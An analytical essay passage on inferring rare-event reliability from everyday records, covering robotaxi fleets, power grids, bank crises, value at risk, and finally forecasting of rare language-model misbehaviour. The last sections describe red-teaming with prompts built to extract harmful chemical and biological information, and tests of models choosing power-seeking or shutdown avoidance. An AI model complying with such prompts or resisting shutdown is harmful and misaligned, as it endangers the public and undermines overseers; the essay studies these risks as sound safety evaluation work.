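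Defenders of the argument can reply that operators know about these problems and can design against them. A large *pooled reserve* is often enough. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each car needed help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 30 would need it at once, and seldom more than 45, so 70 assistants would be plenty. But if a blackout made 829 cars in one city need help 10% of the time, those cars alone would need about 83 assistants. Cars in other cities could wait longer too, unless Waymo had set some staff aside for them.

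The Bank of England could stop the gilt crisis because its reserve was practically unlimited, whereas no taxi company can find hundreds of trained assistants in an hour.

Limiting requests, as Waymo's blackout marker does, lets the existing reserve of remote staff serve more cars. But it also removes a safety check, and how much that matters depends on how often the staff would have told a car to wait. No outsider knows how often that is. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies it asked refused to say how often remote staff step in. The check can also fail. The same report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

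A *safe fallback* needs no help. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Smith wants the industry's definition of a safe fallback to include a minimum standard, and says a car that just pauses in a busy lane, as no human driver would, should arguably count as less autonomous.

However, pulling over can run into the same difficulty as asking for help. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that stopped in bad places. In a storm in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in a neighbourhood of narrow streets and could not clear the road. One car can usually find a space at the kerb, but 50 cars in the same few streets may not all find one, because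 kerb space is a shared reserve as well.

Trials at full scale are the most direct way to find out whether a system can handle many cases at once. California's new rules require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company can offer rides commercially, but a few cars could drive that distance without ever competing for staff or kerb space. SFMTA asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans scaled to fleet size and to test them with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road.

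A company could easily run part of such a trial by sending its remote staff 2,400 simulated requests an hour and timing the answers, without stopping any cars. This would expose a queue like the one in the invented example. It would not show which cars would block each other, or what would happen if the power cut also disabled the mobile network, a possibility that Smith raises. Nobody can stage a sell-off of gilts, so financial regulators have to estimate what all the funds would sell and how far prices would fall. Developers of AI agents have an easier task, since they can give the same unusual situation to a whole simulated fleet.

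A trial also goes out of date as the system grows. In the example, staff who kept up with 150 cars would fail with 800. In August 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of California on behalf of the Public Utilities Commission. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as they had blocked transit in San Francisco, but the commission's staff ruled this outside the scope of their review. They had asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions and found the description adequate, but the approval mentions no trial of those procedures.

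## The argument that one underlying ability covers both cases

People often attribute a system's good record to some quality it has. A hospital that treats its routine patients well presumably has skilled doctors and competent managers, and both should help in an epidemic too. This argument can apply even if the hospital has never faced anything like an epidemic, but it holds only if a general ability, such as skill or good management, produced the everyday success and will also decide what happens in the rare event.

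A competing explanation is that the hospital does well with routine patients because it spends its money on them. It may have spent on day surgery what another hospital spent on isolation wards and a stock of masks. If so, a good record shows where limited resources went, and a better one may mean that less is left for an epidemic.

Both explanations can be true of one system. In the invented call centre, an agent who is patient and well informed on Monday morning will be patient and well informed at night. But if the manager moves one of the three night agents to the Monday shift, Monday's capacity rises from 400 calls an hour to 410 and its queue gets a little shorter. The night shift's capacity falls from 30 calls an hour to 20, which is exactly the number that come in, so it has no slack, but Monday's figures don't include this loss.

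### Highly optimized tolerance

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle developed a theory of systems like this in *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999). The paper describes systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned to perform well despite uncertainty. These systems are efficient and cope well with the disturbances they were designed for, but they are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

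Suppose a forest manager can afford only a limited length of firebreak, a strip without trees that stops a fire from spreading. Most sparks fall near the road, so the manager cuts most of the breaks there, and fires near the road stay small. A spark in the remote part of the forest is unlikely, but the fire it starts can burn a long way before reaching a break.

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, turn this into a short optimization problem. Event i has probability p_i, the designer gives it r_i units of resource, and it causes a loss l_i if it happens. Leaving out constants that do not affect the best allocation, the loss is

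l_i = r_i^(−b)

where b measures how strongly resources reduce losses. If b = 1, doubling the resource halves the loss, and if b = 2, doubling it cuts the loss to a quarter. The designer has R units in total and wants the smallest average loss:

minimize Σ p_i · r_i^(−b), with Σ r_i = R

At the best allocation, the designer cannot gain by moving a little resource from one event to another. An extra sliver of resource must therefore reduce the average loss by the same amount wherever it goes. That reduction is the derivative of the event's term in the sum, with the sign reversed, so for some constant λ every event satisfies

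b · p_i · r_i^(−(1+b)) = λ

Solving for r_i gives

r_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+b))

With b = 1, the designer gives each event resources in proportion to the square root of its probability. Suppose the common event has probability 0.99 and the rare one 0.01. The square roots are about 0.995 and 0.1, so a designer with 10.95 units gives 9.95 to the common event and 1.0 to the rare one. The losses are then 0.10 and 1.0. This split minimizes the average loss, but the loss in the rare event is about ten times as large as in the common one.

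The designer gives the rare event 9% of the resources, although it makes up only 1% of events. The table compares this design with three others.

| Design | Units for common event | Units for rare event | Loss in common event | Loss in rare event | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 9.95 | 1.00 | 0.101 | 1.00 | 0.110 |
| Half a unit moved to the common event | 10.45 | 0.50 | 0.096 | 2.00 | 0.115 |
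| Equal split | 5.475 | 5.475 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Best on average, with twice the resources | 19.90 | 2.00 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.055 |

The first three designs use the same total. Among them, designs with smaller everyday losses have larger losses in the rare event, so a buyer who chose by everyday losses would pick the one that does worst in the rare event. Its weakness would be hard to spot even in a complete set of accounts, because moving the half unit doubles the rare loss but raises the average loss by only about 5%.

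The fourth design supports the opposite conclusion. Doubling the resources halves both losses, so a buyer comparing the first design with the fourth would be right to trust the one with the better everyday record. A good record is therefore a good sign when systems differ mainly in how many resources they have, but a bad sign when they differ mainly in how they divide them.

All of this assumes the designer knows the probabilities. Doyle and Carlson warn that wrong probabilities can lead to disastrous allocations, particularly for events that seem improbable and so receive few resources. If the rare event in the example really has a probability of 10%, the supposedly best design loses 0.19 on average, slightly more than the equal split. An event the designer left off the list gets no dedicated resources.

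The evidence that real systems follow the model is limited. Doyle and Carlson found that its predictions closely fit the sizes of 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land and about 130,000 web downloads. But they acknowledge that nobody planned the forests or the websites by solving such a problem. They also note that fires without human intervention had much the same size distribution, which makes it less likely that firebreak placement explains the pattern. The model shows that a designer can have good reason to accept worse results in the rare event, but it doesn't show whether the people who run a particular hospital or grid have done so.

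### Small and large blackouts

Spare capacity can also disappear without anyone deciding to move it. Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and Ian Dobson built a simulation called OPA in which a power grid develops over many years. Demand grows slightly every day, using up the grid's spare capacity. Occasionally a line fails and its flow shifts to other lines, some of which may overload and fail too. Blackouts prompt the simulated engineers to repair the affected lines and give them more capacity, which restores what growing demand had used up.

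In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Vickie Lynch used the simulation to test ways of preventing blackouts. One method represented operators who can deal with a few overloaded lines but not with many at once. It made small blackouts rarer but could make large ones more frequent. With fewer small blackouts to prompt upgrades, the grid ran closer to its limits, so more lines were close to failing when a disturbance was too big for the operators to handle.

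A later version measured this stress directly, as the average share of each line's capacity in use. In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system*, Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020) added random bursts of demand to a simulated grid with 617 lines. Blackouts became more frequent but smaller on average, and the stress on the lines fell, because each blackout led to more capacity.

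In the same simulations, one method prevented small blackouts without making large ones more likely. Appliances such as boilers and washing machines postponed a burst when total demand was high and started once it had fallen. With moderate bursts, blackouts were no more frequent overall than in a grid without bursts. Medium-sized blackouts became somewhat more common, but the largest did not. The method worked because it moved demand to hours when the grid had spare capacity. The controls the group had studied earlier could not do this because they worked in steps of a whole day. The method was less successful with larger bursts, partly because the postponed demand began to cause blackouts at night.

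Carreras and colleagues also describe an older scheme in which appliances wait whenever the grid's frequency leaves a set range. This reduces small and medium frequency swings but makes large ones more likely, because many waiting appliances sometimes start together. A revised scheme almost eliminates the large swings by letting appliances in a group coordinate, so that one switches off as another switches on. An engineer who wants to know whether suppressing small failures will cause large ones should therefore ask what happens to the demand that the small failure would have dealt with, or to the upgrade it would have prompted.

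The OPA researchers linked their simulation to a broader theory called *self-organized criticality*. Its standard example is a sandpile onto which grains fall one at a time. The slope steepens until avalanches of all sizes bring it back to the same critical angle, and then it steepens again. In a power grid, growing demand corresponds to the falling grains, and blackouts correspond to the avalanches.

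Real blackouts only partly fit the sandpile model. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen examined the North American record that the OPA researchers had used, with 435 blackouts from 1984 to 1998, and a longer version with 646 up to 2002. If the grid behaved like a sandpile, waits between blackouts should become exponentially rarer as they get longer, but Weron and Simonsen found more very long waits than that. They also found that about 30% of blackouts came in July and August, which make up only 17% of the year, whereas the earlier analysis had detected no seasonal pattern. They did confirm that large blackouts are much more common than an exponential distribution of sizes would imply.

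These findings are a problem for the sandpile, but less of one for the result about small blackouts. Hot summers could cluster blackouts, with long gaps between clusters, even if each blackout still prompted upgrades. A better reason to doubt the result is that the simulated engineers always strengthen the lines after a blackout, whereas real owners may not, as in Texas after the 2011 freeze. If failures do not lead to repairs, preventing small blackouts does not reduce the number of repairs.

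### Banks before and during the financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2008 hit hundreds of banks at about the same time, and each had a record from ordinary years. So researchers could check whether the banks that did best in good times also did best in the crisis.

In *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, Beltratti and Stulz (2009) studied 98 banks, each with more than $50 billion of assets, in 20 countries. From July 2007 to December 2008, the banks' shares lost 54% on average. The table compares the quarter of banks whose shares lost the most with the quarter whose shares lost the least.

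| | Worst quarter in the crisis | Best quarter in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | −87.4% | −16.6% |
| Share return in 2006 | +33.1% | +7.8% |
| Pre-tax profit in 2006, as a share of assets | 1.03% | 1.28% |
| Equity at the end of 2006, as a share of assets | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Deposits at the end of 2006, as a share of assets | 52.7% | 72.7% |

The banks with the worst shareholder returns in the crisis tended to be those with the best returns in 2006. Each extra percentage point of return in 2006 went with a crisis return 0.33 to 0.71 points lower, depending on which other factors the regression included. A bank whose 2006 return was one standard deviation above average would be predicted to return 7 to 16 points less in the crisis than an average bank.

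The relation is weaker in some samples. It was no longer statistically significant when Beltratti and Stulz included banks with as little as $10 billion of assets. They later extended the study of large banks to 164 banks in 31 countries, and Stulz's slides, *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?* (2012), give the new figures. One quarter of the banks gained 39% in 2006 and lost 85% in the crisis, while another gained 26% and lost 15%. The slides label these groups by their 2006 returns, but the banks were probably sorted by crisis returns, as in the first study, because the true top and bottom quarters for 2006 would almost certainly be further apart. If so, the gap in 2006 returns shrank from 25 percentage points in the first study to 13. The published version, *The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012), still reports that banks that did better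 in the crisis had lower returns just before it.

A high share return is also an imperfect measure of everyday success, because it partly reflects how much investors have changed their minds. Profits are a more direct measure. In 2006 they were slightly higher at the banks that would do best in the crisis, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The profit figures therefore do not support treating success in good times as either a good or a bad sign.

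Borrowing more can both raise shareholders' returns in ordinary years and deepen their losses in a crisis. In an invented example, two banks each hold £100 billion of assets. Bank A has £5 billion of equity, the part that belongs to its shareholders, and Bank B has £10 billion. Both borrowed the rest. In a good year each earns £1 billion after interest, a return of 20% for A's shareholders and 10% for B's. In a bad year each loses £4 billion, which wipes out 80% of A's equity and 40% of B's. An investor who looked only at good years would conclude that A had the better managers, even if both banks had made the same loans.

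The real figures are consistent with this. The banks that did best in the crisis had more equity and relied more on deposits, which are usually a steadier source of money than short-term market loans. According to Stulz, some conventional measures had made these banks look riskier in 2006. Their shares had swung more for reasons specific to each bank, and a standard estimate put them closer to default. But their ratio of tangible equity to liabilities was 50% higher, and this was a better guide to how they would do in the crisis than the stability of their share prices.

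If good governance is a general ability, a well-run board should help a bank in any year, but banks with higher-scoring boards did worse in the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, scored boards on 25 features that governance advisers recommend, such as independence from management. In the 98-bank sample, each extra point went with a crisis return 3 to 5 percentage points lower. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that banks with such boards took more of the risks that the market was rewarding before the crisis. If so, by representing shareholders well, the boards pushed the banks towards risks that turned out badly.

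A bank's record in an earlier crisis was much more informative. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors worldwide rushed to sell risky assets. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had rarely had a losing month, lost 44% of its capital in August alone. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, asked whether the banks that suffered most in 1998 did so again ten years later. They compared the prediction that these banks would do better because they had learned from the crisis with the prediction that they would do badly again because they had kept the business model that made them vulnerable.

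The researchers measured how far the shares of 347 US banks and similar firms fell from 3 August 1998 to their lowest point that year. The average fall was 26%. Each percentage point lost in 1998 was associated with a further loss of 0.66 points a year from July 2007 to December 2008. With other factors such as size and leverage (the ratio of assets to equity) held constant, a bank that did one standard deviation worse in 1998 did about 6 points a year worse in the later crisis. A one-standard-deviation difference in leverage was associated with a difference of about 7 points. By the end of 2009, 26 of the firms (7.5%) had failed, and a result one standard deviation worse in 1998 was associated with a chance of failure 5 percentage points higher.

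Nearly all of this effect came from the banks that had done worst in 1998. The bottom fifth returned about 17 percentage points a year less in the later crisis than the top fifth, after allowing for other factors, but the three groups in between did not differ significantly from the top. So the 1998 record could be used to identify especially fragile banks, but not to distinguish unusually sturdy banks from average ones. The effect also appeared only among the larger half of the banks.

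Some bankers said they had learned from 1998. In March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, its chief executive told the *New York Times*, "We learned a ton in '98". A senior executive at Credit Suisse, which came through relatively well, also credited the lessons of 1998. Such lessons may have helped individual banks, but they were not enough to reverse the general pattern.

Chief executives' personalities do not seem to explain the pattern either, since a bank's performance in 1998 predicted its performance in the later crisis about equally well whether or not it still had the same chief executive. The banks that did badly both times tended to rely on short-term funding, have high leverage and have grown fast in the three years before each crisis. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012), summarizing the published paper, describes the findings as consistent with a lasting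 risk culture or business model.

The study has two limits that matter for inferring performance under rare stress from performance under common stress. It covers only firms still in business at the end of 2006, so it omits banks that failed between 1998 and 2006. The two crises were also similar, since in both, forced sales drove down prices and investors fled to safe assets. A bank's performance in 1998 may be a much weaker guide to how it would fare in a crisis with another cause. For example, heavy reliance on deposits was associated with better results in 2008, but it did not save Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when its depositors withdrew their money at the same time.

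### Shared and dedicated resources

How well everyday success predicts reliability in a rare event depends on whether the resource behind that success also works in the rare event. A *shared resource* helps in whichever event occurs, so strengthening it improves the results in both. For example, a fire crew with a truck can drive to a fire beside the road or on the far side of the forest. A firebreak beside the road is a *dedicated resource* because it cannot stop a fire on the far side. When each event needs its own dedicated resource and the budget is fixed, the two events compete for funding.

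If the forest manager in the example spends all 10.95 units on the crew, and the crew is as effective per unit as firebreaks, the loss is 0.09 in both the common and the rare event. Usually, though, a resource that can go anywhere is less effective than one built for a particular place. At 80% effectiveness, the crew keeps the loss to 0.114 in both events. The best set of firebreaks loses nearly nine times as much in the rare event but about 4% less on average, so a manager who cares only about the average loss would choose the firebreaks. The crew has the lower average loss only if it is at least 83% as effective as firebreaks.

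This is a reason to be suspicious of systems tuned hard for average performance. The tuning tends to replace shared resources with dedicated ones that are slightly better in the usual case. But many calls for help at once can overwhelm a shared crew, such as Waymo's remote staff.

A bank's equity absorbs losses from Russian bonds as readily as losses from American mortgages, so the same resource helps in both crises. But holding more equity lowers the return to shareholders in a good year. This could explain why banks with higher returns in 1998 also tended to have higher returns in 2008, while banks with higher returns in 2006 tended to have lower ones. A bank's equity in good years is therefore a better guide to how it will fare in a crisis than its returns to shareholders.

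Even if systems with better everyday records also do better in emergencies, that correlation does not settle the matter. A patient choosing between two hospitals could reasonably use it, but it might arise only because rich hospitals can afford more of everything, like the design with twice the resources. A manager under pressure to improve the everyday figures may have no extra money, and can move the half unit from the rare event to the common one instead. The everyday figures then improve by 5% and the loss in the emergency doubles, even though the correlation across hospitals was real.

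A more reliable approach is to split everyday success into its causes and ask whether each will be present in the rare event. General skill is often the cause most likely to carry over, in AI models as in people, though only tests can settle how far a model's skill extends to rare conditions. Nurses who quickly notice that a patient is getting worse will also notice it in an epidemic, as long as there are enough of them. The hospital's day surgery record is some evidence of that skill, but it is no evidence of how many ventilators the hospital has.

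## The argument that failure rates can be extrapolated into the tail

A system that has never failed may still have come close, and its record often shows how close. The call centre's 200 good Mondays include a few on which the agents could barely keep up. An analyst can plot how often each level of strain occurred and extend the plot to levels that have not yet occurred. This uses more of the record than counting successes does.

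Premise 1: Among the outcomes on record, frequency falls in a regular way as outcomes get more extreme.

Premise 2: It goes on falling in the same way beyond the record.

Conclusion: The curve that fits the recorded outcomes also gives the frequency of more extreme ones.

Suppose that one Monday in ten has more than 340 calls an hour, and one in 100 has more than 380. On the simplest curve through these points, each additional 40 calls an hour makes a Monday ten times rarer. The forty agents can answer 400 calls an hour, so they should fall behind on one Monday in 316, or about once in six years. On another curve through the same points, each further increase of about 12% makes a Monday ten times rarer, and the agents should fall behind on one Monday in 289. These estimates are so close that the manager hardly needs to know which curve is right.

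For the 900-call morning, the first curve gives one Monday in 10^15 and the second gives one in about 5.6 billion. Both are probably far too optimistic, because the curves describe how much ordinary Mondays vary, and 900 calls would most likely come from a storm that triples the usual number. If such a storm hits on a Monday once in 50 years, the true figure is one in 2,600.

### Extreme value theory

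Extreme value theory gives analysts some guidance in choosing a curve. If they take the largest value from each of many large samples and suitably rescale these maxima, any stable pattern that emerges must belong to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. This result resembles the better-known one about averages, which tend to follow a bell curve almost regardless of how the individual values are distributed.

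A companion result describes all the values above a high threshold. The chance that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each further step of the same size makes a value rarer by the same factor. This is the Gumbel case. If ξ is positive (Fréchet), the tail is heavier, and very large values are much more common. If ξ is negative (Weibull), there is a maximum that no value can exceed.

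The shape matters more the further one extrapolates. Suppose a bank loses more than £10 million on one day in 100, and σ is £1 million. The table shows the losses it should expect to exceed on rarer days.

| Shape ξ | One day in 1,000 | One day in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | £11.7 million | £13.1 million |
| 0 | £12.3 million | £19.2 million |
| 0.3 | £13.3 million | £59.5 million |

The theory does not determine which row applies, so the bank has to estimate ξ from its own large losses. A record of 1,000 days contains only about ten losses above £10 million. An estimate from ten values has a standard error of about 0.3, so the bank could easily mistake one row for the next.

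The standard results also assume that the values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. They hold exactly only in the limit, and the theory does not specify how high the threshold must be for a good approximation. In *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory* (1998), Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair judged the then-recent optimism about the theory in finance "partly appropriate but also partly exaggerated".

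### Value at risk and the traffic-light test

Large banks have estimated the tails of their trading losses since the early 1990s. A bank's *value at risk* is the loss it should exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. If its one-day value at risk at 99% is £10 million, it can expect to lose more than £10 million on one trading day in 100. Such a day is called a breach.

The most common method is *historical simulation*. The bank applies each day's market movements from the past few years to its current holdings and finds the loss that only 1% of those days exceed. Three years contain seven or eight such days, so the estimate doesn't require extrapolating beyond the recorded data. This is about the most modest use of tail statistics, but it is still hard to check.

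In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a check in which supervisors count the breaches in the latest 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four breaches put the bank's model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Under the current rules, a multiplier used in setting the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five breaches and 2.00 at ten.

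If the true chance of a breach is q each day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k breaches is

C(250, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the results for a sound model, with q = 1%, and for a model that breaches twice as often as it should.

| Breaches in 250 days | Sound model (1%) | Twice the stated rate (2%) |
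|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| Four or fewer | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Five or more | 10.8% | 56.1% |

A sound model therefore leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, while a model with twice the stated breach rate stays in it in about 44%. Moving the boundary reduces one error and increases the other, so the committee has an amber zone, where supervisors ask for more information before they act. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) acknowledged that such tests have limited power to tell accurate models from inaccurate ones. A year of data that can barely distinguish a breach rate of one day in 100 from one in 50 cannot confirm a claimed rate of one in 10,000.

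The calculation also assumes that days are independent, which is not true in a crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, examined the daily figures of five large US banks. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no breaches. During the financial crisis, they had breaches on between 2.7% and 10% of days, mostly in clusters. Over the whole period, the breach rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from the expected 1%. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run average would have missed that the models were too cautious before the crisis and failed repeatedly during it.

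The models failed partly because they adjusted too slowly. They drew on one to five years of market history, so at the start of the crisis they still mostly reflected calm markets. O'Brien and Szerszeń also tried models that reacted quickly to recent swings in each bank's trading results. These still had too many breaches in the crisis, but the breaches no longer clustered. Their updated study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), found that the banks' own figures became too cautious again after the crisis.

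### Two portfolios with the same breach rate

The number of breaches doesn't show how much each one costs. Suppose portfolios A and B both have a value at risk of £10 million, and both breach it on one day in 100. A loses £11 million in every breach. B loses £11 million in nine out of ten breaches, but £500 million in one out of ten. B's losses could follow this pattern if, for example, its owner sells other investors insurance against a market crash.

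The traffic-light test cannot distinguish these portfolios, however many years it runs, because they have the same chance of any given number of breaches. A supervisor who looked at the sizes of the losses would probably not notice a difference within a year either. B loses £500 million on one day in 1,000, so it has a 78% chance of going 250 days without such a loss.

*Expected shortfall*, the average loss on the days beyond a chosen cut-off, does distinguish A from B. On breach days A loses £11 million on average, and B loses £59.9 million. In 2016 the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its capital rules to capture "tail risk", although the traffic-light test still counts breaches.

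The new measure is better, but adopting it doesn't give a bank the data needed to estimate it. In the 78% of years without a £500 million loss, a bank that averaged B's losses on breach days would get £11 million, the same as for A. The bank could use extreme value theory to estimate the losses that had not happened yet. When O'Brien and Szerszen tried this on their banks' trading results, the estimates of average losses on breach days were reasonably close before the crisis but too low during it.

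### The 25-standard-deviation days

In August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares suffered unusually large losses within a few days. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund was down 27% for the year. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how long one would have to wait for a 25-standard-deviation loss if daily losses followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. A loss of at least two standard deviations should occur on about one trading day in 44, and a loss of at least five about once in 14,000 years. For 25 standard deviations, the wait is about 1.3 × 10^135 years. Dowd and colleagues suggested that the bank was either incredibly unlucky or incompetent.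 Viniar may not have meant that losses were normally distributed, since one can measure a loss in standard deviations without assuming a normal distribution.

They dismissed the reply that real losses have heavier tails as irrelevant, arguing that even if the true probability were larger by a factor of 10^100, the event would still be practically impossible. But a heavier tail can make a much larger difference. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb recalls two partners of Long-Term Capital Management describing its collapse in 1998 as a ten-standard-deviation event. The chance of such a loss is about one in 10^23 under a normal curve, but one in 203 under a heavy-tailed curve of the same scale. Under the same heavy-tailed curve, a 25-unit loss has a chance of about one in 1,250, or once in five years of trading.

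Taleb's comparison is deliberately extreme. His heavy-tailed curve has an infinite standard deviation, so the comparison is really in units of scale. The curve also implies a three-unit loss about once a month, against once in three years for the normal curve, so a year or two of daily prices would usually show which curve fits better. But his argument about evidence is sound. Suppose someone gives the heavy-tailed curve one chance in ten billion of being right. After a single ten-unit loss, the odds in its favour are about 65 billion to one. A loss that is practically impossible under a model is much stronger evidence that the model is wrong than that the loss was bad luck.

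A heavier tail would have made the losses less surprising, but it would not have explained why similar funds lost money in the same week. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings in a hurry, which moved prices against funds with similar holdings, and that those funds then cut their own positions and moved prices further. The losses began on 7 and 8 August, when the stock market as a whole moved relatively little, and partly reversed on 10 August. In its statement of 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) also mentioned an increase in "overlapping trades".

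Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative, because they had no access to the funds' records and relied on a simulated trading strategy and published returns. If they are right, the funds' daily record measured how prices moved when their rivals were not all selling the same shares. Adding an earlier crisis to the record might not have helped, because the simulated strategy, which lost heavily in August 2007, showed no sign of stress in August 1998.

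### Forecasting a language model's worst responses

Developers of language models also want to know about events too rare to appear in their tests. They have an advantage over banks because they can measure how likely a model was to misbehave on each prompt, even if it behaved well. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one in 1,000 chance of complying, and running the same prompt many times would reveal this.

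*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set. The method has four steps.

1. Take a random sample of prompts, such as 1,000, and find the probability p that each one produces the bad behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million gives about −2.6, 1% gives −1.5, and 50% gives 0.4.
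3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the line has a = −4.6 and b = −13.8. The worst of 1,000 prompts then has about a 1% chance of producing the bad behaviour. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 19%, and for the worst of 10 million about 55%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response to each would probably not have produced the behaviour at all.

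The straight line comes from the Gumbel case of extreme value theory, in which the logarithm of the share falls in proportion to the score. The theory also allows two other shapes. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel case by analogy with the regular way language models' prediction errors fall as training increases. The line was therefore a reasonable guess that they still had to test.

The main test covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts about each, designed to extract harmful information. The test used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The measured behaviour was usually the output of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation.

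The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. That is impressive for a sample a hundredth of the size, but some forecasts missed by a lot. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In absolute terms, the average error was less than two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

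For safety, the most important measure is how often a forecast is too low. The line underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a bell curve that Jones and colleagues fitted to all the scores in the sample. The bell curve did worse because it mostly described typical prompts, whereas the line used only the ten closest to failure.

The gap was larger in forecasts of how common a bad kind of prompt would be, such as one that gives a key word in a harmful answer at least a 50% chance. On average, the line was wrong by a factor of about six and the bell curve by a factor of about 4,500. A developer with a long record of easy prompts should therefore pay most attention to the few that nearly went wrong.

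The forecasts also help assess the risk that accumulates across many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one in a million chance of producing a harmful response, there is a 63% chance that at least one response will be harmful. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when every individual probability was low.

They also tested less hostile conditions. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the sample have made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the average error was 14 points.

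In all these tests, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the sample, and both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they did not test that. They also note that real attackers adapt their prompts to the model.

### Why a forecast can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum set out two assumptions behind the forecast: that the line stays straight over the whole range of the forecast, and that the sample includes the kinds of prompt that will score highest in use.

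They illustrate the second assumption with a type of prompt that makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, and that accounts for only one in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would contain 0.01 of these on average, so it would have a 99% chance of containing none. A deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about 100. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 million random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

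Suppose that, according to the line fitted to the million test prompts, the worst of ten billion prompts has a 2% chance of producing a harmful response. The 100 dangerous prompts might each have a 90% chance. None of them was in the test, so the line would be the same whether their chance was 90% or zero.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into several parts:

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kind + remainder

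The noise term comes from chance in which prompts are sampled. The curvature term is negative if the tail is heavier than the line implies, and positive if it is lighter. The missing-kind term is zero if the sample represents every relevant kind of prompt, but it makes the forecast too low if the sample lacks a riskier kind that appears in use.

With ten points on the line, the noise term tends to make the forecast too high. The usual formula treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on the logarithmic scale that score is rarer on average, so the line is usually too steep. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. If so, the forecasts' apparent caution is a side effect of the formula and does not protect against leaving out a kind of prompt, which can have a much larger effect.

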